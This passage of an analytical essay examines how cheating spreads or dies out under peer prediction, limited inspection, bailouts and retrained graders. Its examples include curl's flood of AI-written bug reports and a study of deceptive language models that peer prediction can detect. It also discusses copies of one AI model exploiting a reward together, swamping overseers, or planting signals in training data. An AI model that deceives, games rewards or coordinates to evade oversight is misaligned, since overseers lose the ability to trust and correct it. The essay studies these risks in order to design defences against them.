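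Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes tested the rules on those 104 questions, which came from 17 online courses with 325,523 grades in total. They tried 100 random starting mixtures for each question, and correlated agreement was among the rules that most reliably led to honest grading. A rival rule did about as well when each essay had a very large number of graders, but worse with three, which is more realistic for a course. The simulations treat the students' actual grades as their honest opinions. They also assume that honest grading takes no effort, and they don't include swapped labels or cues like length, so they leave out the strategies most likely to defeat these rules.

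### Checking some reports against a trusted grader

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no payment rule can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid stable outcome if the payer sees only the agents' reports and doesn't know in advance how their impressions are distributed. This is because the payer can't tell the opinion it wants from any other signal the agents share, such as a cue.

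A trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, can provide an outside check. In the simplest scheme, the assistant regrades a random fraction p of the essays, and agents earn a bonus for agreeing with the assistant on those and fixed pay for the rest. Suppose the bonus works like the repaired payment, the assistant's opinion matches an honest agent's 70% of the time, and reading an essay costs 0.05. The premium for reporting the length is then 0.05 − 0.2p, so honest agents do better once p is above a quarter, however many others cheat.

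Using peer prediction to reward agreement on the unchecked essays works worse than paying a fixed amount for them. With peer prediction, agents who all report the length would earn 0.5 on every unchecked essay, and they would all earn more by being honest only if the assistant checked more than 70% of the essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that the fixed-payment scheme needs fewer checks than a scheme that combines checks with any of the suitable peer-prediction rules they knew of. They also mention that the fixed-payment scheme had worked well over three years in a large class.

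*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) replies that this result depends on the strong assumption that agents who make no effort all see exactly the same cue. In its worked example, using a cue that two agents read the same way less than 70% of the time would pay less than reporting honestly. But the paper accepts that many real settings have cues that take little effort to read, so the criticism could still be very strong. Some newer rules try to deal with such cues by paying careful agents to predict what careless ones will say.

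### Token holders settle a bet

The betting site Polymarket settles disputed bets by a vote among holders of a token called UMA. Those with more tokens have more votes. Holders who vote with the majority do better than those who vote against it, so the payments resemble output agreement.

In June 2026, UMA voters voted on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, had sold any by May 31. The Defiant (2026) reports that people had traded more than $60 million on the question. Strategy disclosed on June 1 that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 98.6% of the voting power still supported "No".

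The wording of the bet may have given voters a reason to vote "No", since the disclosure came after the deadline and even critics called the rules ambiguous. The near-unanimous vote isn't much evidence either way. Before it, two proposed settlements had already been "No", and a "No" share cost 89 cents, compared with 12 for "Yes". Anyone who only wanted to be in the majority could have voted without reading Strategy's filing. The filing was an outside check, but it affected the result only to the extent that voters used it.

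Some voters also have more at stake than their voting rewards. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* describes a prominent UMA voter who admitted that he regularly voted on bets in which he held a position. He argued that the alternative was voters with no conflict of interest who didn't understand the markets.

### Language models as reporters

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant t's answer is, first without help and then after seeing participant s's answer. Participant s scores

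log P(answer of t | answer of s) − log P(answer of t),

added up over the other participants. If seeing the first answer doubles the probability of the second, for instance, the score is about 0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer, and the method works on long written reasoning, where exact matches would be very rare.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

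In evaluations, the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it has just read, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

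The advantage doesn't extend to strong experts or to every subject. In one comparison, scores from a 500-million-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. The same model used as an ordinary judge had a correlation of 0.24. Average scores followed accuracy closely in mathematics and hardly at all in the humanities. In general knowledge, they tended to be higher when accuracy was lower.

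The paper's theorems concern one participant deviating at a time. If all the participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers go together, a participant can't gain by deceiving while the others are honest, and no other stable outcome pays more. A second theorem shows that this holds approximately for agents with different beliefs, if the pool is large and diverse. So D(0), the premium for deceiving when everyone else is honest, isn't positive in the first case and is at most slightly positive in the second. The theorems don't rule out a tipping share above zero, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research.

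Their appendix contains a first test, with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, of which one, two or three were told to deceive. When the expert was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. The premium for deceiving therefore became positive when deceivers made up somewhere between a quarter and half of the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better than two deceivers, and the results for three were mixed. Qiu and colleagues also calculated what each participant would have scored by switching between honesty and deception. With the smaller expert, honesty gave higher scores overall in all three groups.

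A weak expert may therefore raise the tipping share or even remove it. But these deceivers were following a prompt and hadn't learned to coordinate for a higher score. Models trained on the score for long enough might find a feature like essay length that makes their answers easy to predict from one another but has nothing to do with whether the answers are true.

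## Overseers with limited capacity to inspect or punish

A teaching assistant who regrades a quarter of all essays can deter students from grading carelessly, however many try it, but more essays mean more work. Many overseers can't increase their capacity to match. A tax office has a fixed number of auditors, and a reviewer has limited time. If rule-breaking spreads while the overseer's capacity stays the same, each rule-breaker may be less likely to be punished.

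### Fifty inspections for a thousand agents

Suppose an exploit earns an agent 1 more unit of reward than honest work, but an agent that uses it loses 10 units if inspected. There are 1,000 agents, and the inspectors can examine 50 each round.

If the inspectors can pick out exploiters, they spend all 50 inspections on the 1,000x agents who exploit. Each exploiter then has a 0.05/x chance of an inspection and an expected penalty of 0.5/x, so the premium for exploiting is

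D(x) = 1 − 0.5/x

when x is at least 0.05. Below that share the inspectors catch everyone, and the premium is −9. The exploit is self-reinforcing, with a tipping share of one half.

If the inspectors choose agents at random, each agent has a 5% chance of being inspected, whatever the others do. The expected penalty is 0.5 for any share x of agents using the exploit, so the exploit is neutral and its gain always exceeds the expected penalty. A penalty of 30 would raise the expected penalty to 1.5 and deter exploiting at every x.

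| Share of exploiters, x | Premium if inspectors pick out exploiters, penalty 10 | Premium if they choose at random, penalty 10 | Premium if they pick out exploiters, penalty 30 | Premium if they choose at random, penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | 0.5 | −29 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −4 | 0.5 | −14 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

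Recognising exploiters helps an overseer a lot when few agents exploit, but not when all of them do, because any inspection then finds an exploiter. Whether or not the overseer can recognise exploiters, a penalty above 20 deters exploiting at any share of exploiting agents.

Real inspectors usually have some grounds for suspicion, so they fall somewhere in between. If they are nine times as likely to examine an exploiter as an honest agent, the expected penalty is 4.5/(1 + 8x), and the tipping share is about 44%. If they are only twice as likely, the expected penalty starts at 1 and falls as more agents use the exploit, so the exploit pays as soon as any other agent uses it.

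If inspectors can pick out exploiters, the tipping share of one half means 500 agents. With the same 50 inspections in a population of 10,000, the tipping point would still be 500 agents, which is only 5% of the population.

### Enforcement swamping

Mark Kleiman, a crime policy researcher, called this problem "enforcement swamping". *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) gives the example of 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket by parking in spaces meant for shoppers. The one ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a 10% chance of a ticket and an expected fine of $3, so parking illegally is cheaper. If everyone else parks legally, a single offender is sure to get a ticket. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same drivers, fines and ticket-writer. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers,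 where the chance of a ticket is one in three and the expected fine equals the $10 price of parking legally.

The number of tickets is a poor guide to how well enforcement is working. The ticket-writer hands out 100 a day when nobody obeys the rule and none when everybody does. Adding inspectors can therefore reduce both offences and total punishment.

Economists had modelled the idea earlier. In Francis Lui's 1986 model of corruption, officials also consider the bribes they might receive later in their careers, and the same laws could lead to different lasting levels of corruption. Joel Schrag and Suzanne Scotchmer modelled crime in *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Crime* (1997). In *Preventing crime waves* (2009), Bond and Hagerty found that several stable outcomes arise naturally when an authority has to fix its enforcement resources in advance. If the authority could hire inspectors in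 proportion to the number of offenders, the risk to each offender would stay the same and the authority would not be swamped.

The evidence from real crime is much weaker than the models' logic. Crimes cluster in particular places and periods, as the models predict, but the residents of a high-crime neighbourhood also share poverty, local drug markets and other circumstances that could push each of them towards crime separately. Comparing crime rates with arrest rates doesn't settle the question either. If crime rises for any reason and the police force stays the same size, there will probably be fewer arrests per crime, even if no criminal considers the risk of arrest.

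In 1996, Edward Glaeser, Bruce Sacerdote and José Scheinkman found that crime rates differed between American cities, and between parts of New York, by far more than measured local conditions could explain. People influencing one another's decisions to commit crimes could produce this pattern, but so could an important local condition that nobody measured. Even if the influence is real, it might come from friends copying one another, with no change in the risk of punishment. A convincing test of swamping would have to change the number of offenders without changing the police or local conditions, which is very hard to arrange.

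### Concentrating enforcement on one group at a time

A parking authority could end widespread nonpayment by hiring three more ticket-writers. The chance of a ticket would rise to 40% and the expected fine to $12, so some drivers would start to pay for parking. Once 200 were paying, the remaining 800 would face a 50% chance of a ticket and an expected fine of $15. After nearly everyone had started paying, the authority could move the three extra ticket-writers to another car park.

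More surprisingly, Kleiman claims that the original ticket-writer could do it alone by starting every day at the front of the car park. The 100 drivers nearest the front are then certain to get a ticket, so they would rather pay $10 than lose $30. As they leave, the ticket-writer reaches cars further back, until the threat covers the whole car park. Any other order, such as starting with the lowest licence-plate number, would also work as long as drivers can work out who is next.

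*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), in which Kleiman summarises a paper he wrote with Beau Kilmer, illustrates the argument with two people. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authority can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. If the authority announces that it will punish Al when both break the rule, Al obeys. Bob is then the only possible offender, so he obeys too, and the authority doesn't have to punish anyone.

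This depends on the overseer being able to see offences without spending effort on inspection. The ticket-writer can tell at a glance that a row of cars is legally parked, and those cars use up none of the 100 tickets. An auditor who has to read a tax return spends as much effort on an honest one as on a false one. In the case of the 1,000 agents, the overseer would have to keep inspecting the first group at random for as long as it wanted that group to stay honest.

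Concentration would still help, but less. If the overseer spread its 50 random inspections over a named group of 490 agents, each would have about a 10.2% chance of an inspection and an expected penalty of 1.02, just more than the gain from exploiting. The overseer could deter 49% of the population with inspections that would deter nobody if spread evenly. The other 510 agents could exploit without risk. Osofsky's *Concentrated Enforcement in a Best-Case Tax Enforcement Regime* proposes concentrating scarce resources within parts of the economy where few people comply with tax law, partly because each additional unit of enforcement may achieve more than the one before.

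Timing also matters. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) concluded in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that enforcement has more effect before an illegal market has grown. If inspectors can pick out exploiters, making exploitation unprofitable takes more than 100x inspections, where x is the share of agents exploiting. An overseer with 50 inspections needs just over 10 more if it acts when 60% exploit, and just over 50 more if it waits until everyone does.

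Kleiman pointed to two programmes as signs that the approach is feasible. Police in High Point, North Carolina, broke up drug markets with few arrests. In Hawaii's HOPE programme, judges quickly gave people on probation a short jail term whenever they broke a condition, for instance by failing a drug test. In a randomised trial, 21% of HOPE participants were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. But a larger trial at four sites on the US mainland, which Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016, found no overall reduction in rearrests.

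Both trials compared people under two kinds of supervision, so they show whether swift and certain penalties change an individual's behaviour. They don't test the tipping argument directly, because they can't show whether a whole community stays law-abiding after the extra enforcement has moved elsewhere.

Singling out a group can also be unfair, especially if the authority picks people for reasons other than what they have done. Offenders may move elsewhere. In the car park this speeds up the crackdown, because drivers who crowd towards the back leave the front free, but a drug dealer can move to a town outside the scheme. Threats must also be credible. Kleiman recommends announcing a crackdown in advance, since drivers who believe the warning will obey before the ticket-writer arrives, but if the authority bluffs, people will be less likely to believe its next warning.

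An honest population is also still vulnerable to a coordinated attack. If all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, they would swamp the ticket-writer again. Kleiman thought this unlikely unless they met or conspired. Thousands of copies of one AI model might not need to communicate, because whatever led one copy to try an exploit could lead the others to try it at the same time.

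An overseer with a fixed budget could also pay for honesty. *First carrot, then stick* uses the replicator equation to compare rewards with penalties. Suppose the inspectors can recognise honest agents and give 50 of them a reward of 10, instead of penalising 50 exploiters. The premium becomes

D(x) = 1 − 0.5/(1 − x),

which is self-correcting and settles at one half. The reward is worth most to each honest agent when few are honest, and a penalty is most threatening when few exploit. An overseer can therefore use rewards while more than half the agents exploit and switch to penalties once fewer than half do. The premium is then negative everywhere except at exactly one half, where it is zero, and a slightly larger budget would make it negative there too. Rewards cost money every time the overseer pays them, whereas a threat that works costs nothing to carry out, which is another reason to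 switch.

### Software maintainers and AI-written reports

The volunteers and professionals who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have received far more security reports than they can comfortably review. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports were real, but the rate fell below 5% in 2025, when many people sent in reports written by language models. The team then had to read more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, instead of six or seven.

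A fake report took little effort to produce but could take a long time to disprove. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that named a nonexistent function, described a crash that never happened, and included invented output from a debugging tool. Seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

The maintainers first tried to deter the senders. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that Stenberg added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI, but that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January the project stopped paying for reports. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said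 that the payments gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

Fake reports clearly strained the reviewers, but it is less clear that each one made the next more profitable. The team seems to have kept examining reports, and nothing suggests that a fake became more likely to earn money as the number of fakes grew. Penalties were weak from the start because a banned sender lost little. The exploit may well have been close to neutral, offering a small chance of payment for almost no effort however many people used it. Removing the payment lowers the premium on cheating by the same amount however many people cheat, so it would work whether or not fake reports made each other more profitable.

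Money can't fully explain the flood of reports. Stenberg suspects it was a big part of the cause, but other free software projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw little or no increase over the same year.

The decision to end the payments is difficult to judge from its aftermath. Reports declined for a while, then rose to a record high. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the volume was about double the 2025 rate, but the fakes had practically disappeared and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, which would have improved the reports anyway.

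Accurate reports also take time to check. *The pressure*, another of Stenberg's posts, says that the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was spending nearly all his working days on them. His weekly note of October 24, 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the following days. He estimates that each takes hours to days of work. Even at three hours each, a day's ten reports would take 30 hours. In November, a scanning service that the project had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that the service rated 44 of them as low in severity.

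So honest agents can overload an overseer too. If the population grows from 1,000 agents to 4,000 with the same share of exploiters, and the overseer still makes 50 random inspections, the expected penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

The maintainers responded by limiting what came in and by looking for more help:

- They accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls this "possibly our best project decision in a long while".
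- In October they limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not AI had written them.
- From October 26 they moved reports of low and medium severity to a public page, where anyone can help to assess and fix the flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity.

They also considered charging a small fee for each report. That would have made sending many fakes expensive, but Stenberg decided that handling international payments would create more work and that the fee would put off some people with real findings.

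Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, questions whether maintainers still owe outside reporters an answer. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that anyone can now get similar findings by running a language model. The hard part, he argues, is working out which findings are real, and outsiders whom the maintainers don't already trust can't help much with that. Stenberg (2026) doesn't think his project can ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop*, he writes that they are typically accurate and that leaving real flaws unfixed would put users at risk.

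### Banks that fail together

More reviewers would help curl, but some overseers stop punishing because punishing everyone would do too much damage. A government with full legal power to close failed banks may still rescue them when many fail at once. A bank can then gain by taking the same risks as its rivals. This is a reward exploit if the profit is meant to reward sound lending but partly comes from the expected rescue.

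Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) call the problem "too many to fail". Surviving banks can buy the failed ones when there are few, but when many fail, too few healthy buyers remain, and the regulator does better to rescue some or all of the failed banks. The regulator might have preferred to promise beforehand never to rescue them, but keeping that promise after many banks have failed would make things worse.

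An example with two banks shows how this changes their investments. Each bank fails with a probability of 10%. A bank that survives while the other fails buys its rival cheaply and gains 3, and a bank that fails alone gets nothing. If both fail, the government rescues them, which is worth 5 to each. If they invest in unrelated industries, each has a 9% chance of buying the other and a 1% chance of a joint rescue, for an average gain of 0.32. If they invest in the same industry and always fail together, each has a 10% chance of a rescue, for an average gain of 0.5. In this example, banks gain by copying each other whenever a rescue is worth more than buying a failed rival. If a rescue were worth only 2, they would do better to invest in different industries.

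*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) extended the argument to a whole banking system and to how much risk each bank takes. In the paper's model, a central bank rescues troubled banks by making borrowing cheaper, but it can't do this for them alone. Cheap borrowing also funds wasteful projects elsewhere and damages the central bank's reputation for toughness. These side effects are about as bad whether one bank needs help or all of them do, so a rescue is worthwhile only if enough banks are in trouble.

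Suppose the banks together have 100 of their own money, and there is a 25% chance of a crisis. Each 1 they invest pays a safe 0.2 partway through. In a crisis, each 1 invested needs another 1 to finish the project, and outside lenders will provide only 0.8 of that at normal interest rates. A cautious bank keeps the 0.2 available to fill the gap. A bold bank has promised the 0.2 to short-term lenders, who gave it more to invest at the start. In the model, total investment is then 400 if all the banks are cautious and 500 if all are bold.

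| | Cautious banks | Bold banks |
|---|---|---|
| Investment at the start | 400 | 500 |
| Completed in a crisis without a rescue | 400 | 0 |
| Completed in a crisis with a rescue | 400 | 500 |
| Average completed without rescues | 400 | 375 |
| Average completed with rescues | 400 | 500 |

Banks profit from the projects they complete, so taking more risk is profitable only if they expect a rescue. When a rescue comes, a cautious bank has some cash left over, but not enough to match the profit of a bank that took more risk.

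Now suppose that saving the bold banks is worth 25 to the central bank if all of them are bold, and proportionally less if fewer are, while a rescue's side effects do 15 worth of harm. The central bank will step in only if more than 60% of the banks are bold. The premium for boldness is negative below that share and positive above it, so the exploit has a tipping share of 60%. This example simplifies the model, in which the central bank can also choose a smaller cut in borrowing costs, and the banking system can get stuck at intermediate levels of risk.

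Banks in Farhi and Tirole's model also choose when to fail. In ordinary finance theory, an investment is more valuable if it does well when everything else does badly. These banks instead arrange to fail when the others do, because that is when they get help. Breaking up large banks makes no difference in the basic model, since many small banks with the same exposure create the same pressure for a rescue.

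In the model, requiring every bank to keep enough cash for a crisis leaves the central bank no reason to intervene in one, so only the cautious outcome remains. If regulation is expensive, Farhi and Tirole would start with the banks the authorities would be most tempted to rescue. But banks can try to meet the requirement with risky assets that only look safe. In an earlier version of the model, this trick was also self-reinforcing, because a rescue became more likely as more banks used it.

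Promising not to rescue banks is cheaper, but it works only if banks believe the promise. The United States promised an end to bailouts in a 2010 law, and European and international authorities made similar announcements in 2014. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* argues that investors don't believe such promises, and that recent history shows why.

Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç (2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s and found that a government was less likely to close or take over a failing bank if the rest of the banking system was weak. The result held after they accounted for economic conditions, financial crises and the possibility that some banks were too big to fail. This is good evidence that governments are more lenient when many banks are weak, but it doesn't show that banks took similar risks because they expected leniency. Banks in the same country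 can also get into trouble together because they lend to the same economy.

To discipline banks, *Let the Worst One Fail* suggests that the government rank them in a crisis, support those that had performed best, and close the worst or merge them with others. This threat would be credible because the government could still rescue most of the system. Each bank would have a reason to avoid ending up at the bottom, even if all the others were gambling, just as Al obeys because he would be first in line for punishment. The government would need a ranking that banks couldn't easily manipulate, and would have to produce it quickly during the crisis.

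## Evaluators retrained on the output they judge

Retraining an automated grader on the work it has been grading can change what counts as cheating, whereas an overloaded inspector may miss most cheating but still applies the same rules. Agents produce answers, developers update the grader on some of them, and the updated grader determines which answers earn a reward in the next round. A popular exploit will therefore appear often in the grader's training data. Whether retraining then raises or lowers the exploit's reward depends on where the labels in that data come from.

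### How popularity can expose or protect an exploit

Suppose people check 100 randomly chosen answers each round, and the owner retrains the grader on their verdicts. One labelled example is enough for the grader to recognise an exploit from then on. The exploit earns 1 more than honest work if the grader misses it and 1 less if the grader recognises it. When a share x of agents use it, the sample contains no example with probability (1 − x)^100, so the average premium after retraining is

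D(x) = 2(1 − x)^100 − 1.

At x = 0.1%, the sample misses the exploit about 90% of the time and the premium is 0.81. The premium falls to zero at about 0.7% and is −0.27 at 1%. The exploit is self-correcting because it is more likely to be caught as it becomes more common, much as predators get better at spotting a common kind of camouflage.

The premium also depends on whether the owner keeps old labelled examples in the training data. Keeping them prevents the exploit from regaining its extra reward after agents have abandoned it. If the owner retrains only on the latest sample, a rare exploit may drop out of the data, and it then earns extra reward again.

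Suppose nobody checks the answers, and the owner retrains the grader to treat common answers as normal, so that each kind of answer earns a reward equal to its share of the previous round's work. An exploit with share x then earns x and honest work earns 1 − x, so the exploit's premium is D(x) = 2x − 1. A three-way majority vote gives the same premium and the same tipping share of one half.

Many real graders probably learn from a mixture of the two. If a fraction a of the labels come from an outside check that gives honest work 1 and the exploit 0, and the rest reflect popularity, the premium becomes

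D(x) = 2(1 − a)x − 1.

The tipping share rises from 50% to 67% when a quarter of the labels come from outside, and when half do, the exploit gives no advantage at any share below 100%.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The general theory of such loops is called performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. The bank then trains its next model on those defaults.

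A model is "performatively stable" if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the measure of error meets certain conditions and a small change in the model changes the data only a little. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, since the bank's model could be stable because its interest rates cause the defaults it predicts.

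Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, separates the part of an outcome that the model influences from the part it doesn't. Suppose a video site shows videos more prominently when it predicts that people will watch them for longer, and a video's quality alone would get it 10 minutes of watching. Each new prediction is 10 minutes plus β times the previous prediction, where β is the number of minutes of watching that each predicted minute adds. If β = 0.5, the predictions settle at 20 minutes. β is negative when a forecast defeats itself, as when drivers jam the road that a traffic app recommends. With β = −0.5, the prediction would settle at about 6.7 minutes. With β = 1.5, it would grow without limit, but Hardt proved that a large enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining settle again.

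Hardt concludes that a small outside signal can eventually determine the outcome. If clicks depend 90% on a site's own ranking and 10% on quality, a repeatedly retrained model should still end up ranking items by quality. The grader in the previous example needed half its labels from outside to rule out the exploit because its feedback favoured the exploit. Hardt's feedback only repeats whatever the model did before, and the outside signal adds a small correction each time.

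For example, suppose a language model is trained in rounds, each using 10% human text and 90% text from the latest model. Some verbal habit starts out in 30% of the model's answers but only 2% of human-written ones. The excess of 28 percentage points shrinks by a tenth each round, so after seven rounds the habit appears in about 15% of the model's answers. Without any human text it would stay at 30%, because training a model on an exact copy of its own output doesn't change it.

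If a reward also doubles the odds of the habit in the model's text before each retraining, and human text never contains the habit, then with 10% human text the habit spreads from almost nothing to 80% of the model's answers. It dies out only if at least half of the training text is human. The matching condition in Hardt's theorem for uneven feedback is that the outside signal, plus the feedback towards whatever it favours, must be stronger than the feedback towards anything else.

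Keeping old data also slows the correction. Hardt shows that if developers add every round's text to a growing pool, and 10% of each addition is human-written, halving the remaining excess takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These theorems assume unlimited data and perfect retraining, so they show which way a loop tends to move but not how fast a real one would.

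### Planting a signal in the training data

People can also use the loop on purpose. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked how large a group must be to change what a platform's classifier learns. Freelancers on a job site might all put an unusual symbol in their résumés and label themselves software developers. If the classifier learns to connect the symbol with that label, it will classify anyone who uses the symbol as a developer, whatever else their résumé says. Hardt and colleagues have in mind workers with legitimate grievances against a platform, but the method is a reward exploit if the platform means to reward skill.

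Let α be the share of people in the group and S(α) its success, meaning the share of all résumés that would get the target label if someone added the symbol to them. For a classifier that fits its training data as well as possible,

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α]·ξ·Δ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. Δ measures how strongly those résumés point to a label other than the target. It is the largest amount, across all kinds of résumé with the symbol, by which the probability of the most likely label exceeds that of the target label.

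The formula compares the group's résumés with everyone else's résumés that contain the symbol. The group's résumés make up a share α of the data, and all of them have the symbol and the target label. The others make up a share (1 − α)ξ, and they count against the group only to the extent that the strongest rival label is more common among them than the target label. If the symbol is rare, a small group can outweigh them.

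If ξ is 0.1%, Δ is 0.8, and 0.5% of people join, then (1 − α)/α is 199 and the guaranteed success is 1 − 199 × 0.001 × 0.8, or about 84%. The table compares this with the result for a symbol that is ten times as common.

| Share in the group, α | Guaranteed success if 0.1% of ordinary résumés have the symbol | If 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | None |
| 0.5% | 84% | None |
| 1% | 92% | 21% |
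| 5% | 98% | 85% |
| 10% | 99% | 93% |

Real classifiers don't fit their data perfectly, which weakens the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in 2024.

The experiments used 29,783 résumés from a freelancing site and more than 2,000 training runs. A small language model learned to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. The group inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words in its résumés and changed their labels to the one it wanted. It succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés.

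The group needed more members when it couldn't change labels. Only people who already had the target label inserted the dash, and about 10% of them had to take part, which was 1% to 5% of all the data, depending on the label. That was enough to get the target label among the model's predictions, but not to make it the top prediction reliably. Much of the group's influence therefore came from controlling labels, so a platform that labels résumés itself would be harder to influence. Better training didn't protect the classifier, since the group did worse when the model trained for fewer rounds and had learned less of everything, including the dash.

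Hardt and colleagues also consider who would want to join. Suppose membership costs c, members gain S(α), and outsiders gain a fraction γ of that. The premium for joining is

D(α) = (1 − γ)S(α) − c.

With c = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, joining is worthwhile once success exceeds 60%. If success equals the guarantee in the example with the rarer symbol, the tipping share is 0.2%, and everyone has a reason to join above it. However, a freelancer who hears about the symbol could add it after training has finished. If outsiders can do this freely, γ is 1 and the premium is −c at any size, so nobody has a selfish reason to plant the symbol.

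The experiment tested a single round of training, with a group chosen at random. It shows that a small share can shift a classifier's standard, but not whether others would then copy the symbol or whether the platform would notice if they did.

### Several groups at once

A second group can ruin the first one's efforts without meaning to. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), groups that succeeded almost every time on the résumé task when acting alone sometimes saw their success rate fall to nearly 25% when another group acted too. Two groups interfered with each other when they used the same symbol for different labels. Two groups with different symbols and different labels also interfered, because the software that splits text into units for the model treated both symbols as the same one. When these two groups were the same size,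 one did better, and the other needed nearly twice as many members to succeed.

When small groups used another pair of symbols, which the software apparently did tell apart, they performed better together than alone, even though they wanted different labels. Groups with different symbols but the same target label lost little or nothing.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups that changed their film ratings to influence a recommendation system. Two groups that promoted different sets of films helped each other, and so did two groups that tried to push films down the rankings. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, although the researchers had chosen groups with tastes as different as possible.

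Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extended the guarantee to two groups. For well-fitted classifiers, the second group lowers the first one's guaranteed success by

(α₂/α₁) × overlap × conflict,

where α₁ and α₂ are the groups' sizes, the overlap is the share of the second group's data that carries the first group's symbol, and the conflict is Δ measured on that data. If the groups are equally large and a tenth of the second group's résumés carry the symbol with a rival label, the guarantee falls by 10 percentage points. If all of them do, nothing is left of it.

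The same formula covers members who make mistakes, since they act like a second group. In the résumé experiments, mistakes such as using the wrong symbol could reduce success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group making up 0.25% of the population, in which 10% of members made mistakes, could outperform a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the population against 0.225%), so the mistakes seem to have reduced the group's success rather than just wasted those members' effort.

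Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out what happens with any number of groups. Take four groups of 0.25% each, with ξ = 0.1% and Δ = 0.8 as before:

- If all four use the same symbol for the same label, they count as one group of 1%, with a guaranteed success of 92%.
- If each uses a symbol of its own, each has to rely on its own 0.25%, which guarantees about 68%.
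- If they use the same symbol for four different labels, they cancel out and none has any guarantee.

Battiloro and colleagues calculated guarantees, which are lower limits on success, for four groups that made up 40% of a simulated population. When the groups were equally large and all wanted the same label, the average guarantee was 0.97. When they wanted different labels, it was close to zero. The researchers also trained classifiers on simulated data and on US census data, with two groups each time. One type of classifier met the guarantee in all 60 set-ups and the other in 58, though in 17 of the 60 the guarantee was too weak to be informative.

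Copies of one AI model could plant the same signal without any instructions, simply because they share the same habits.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI found a harmless habit of this kind in its own models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

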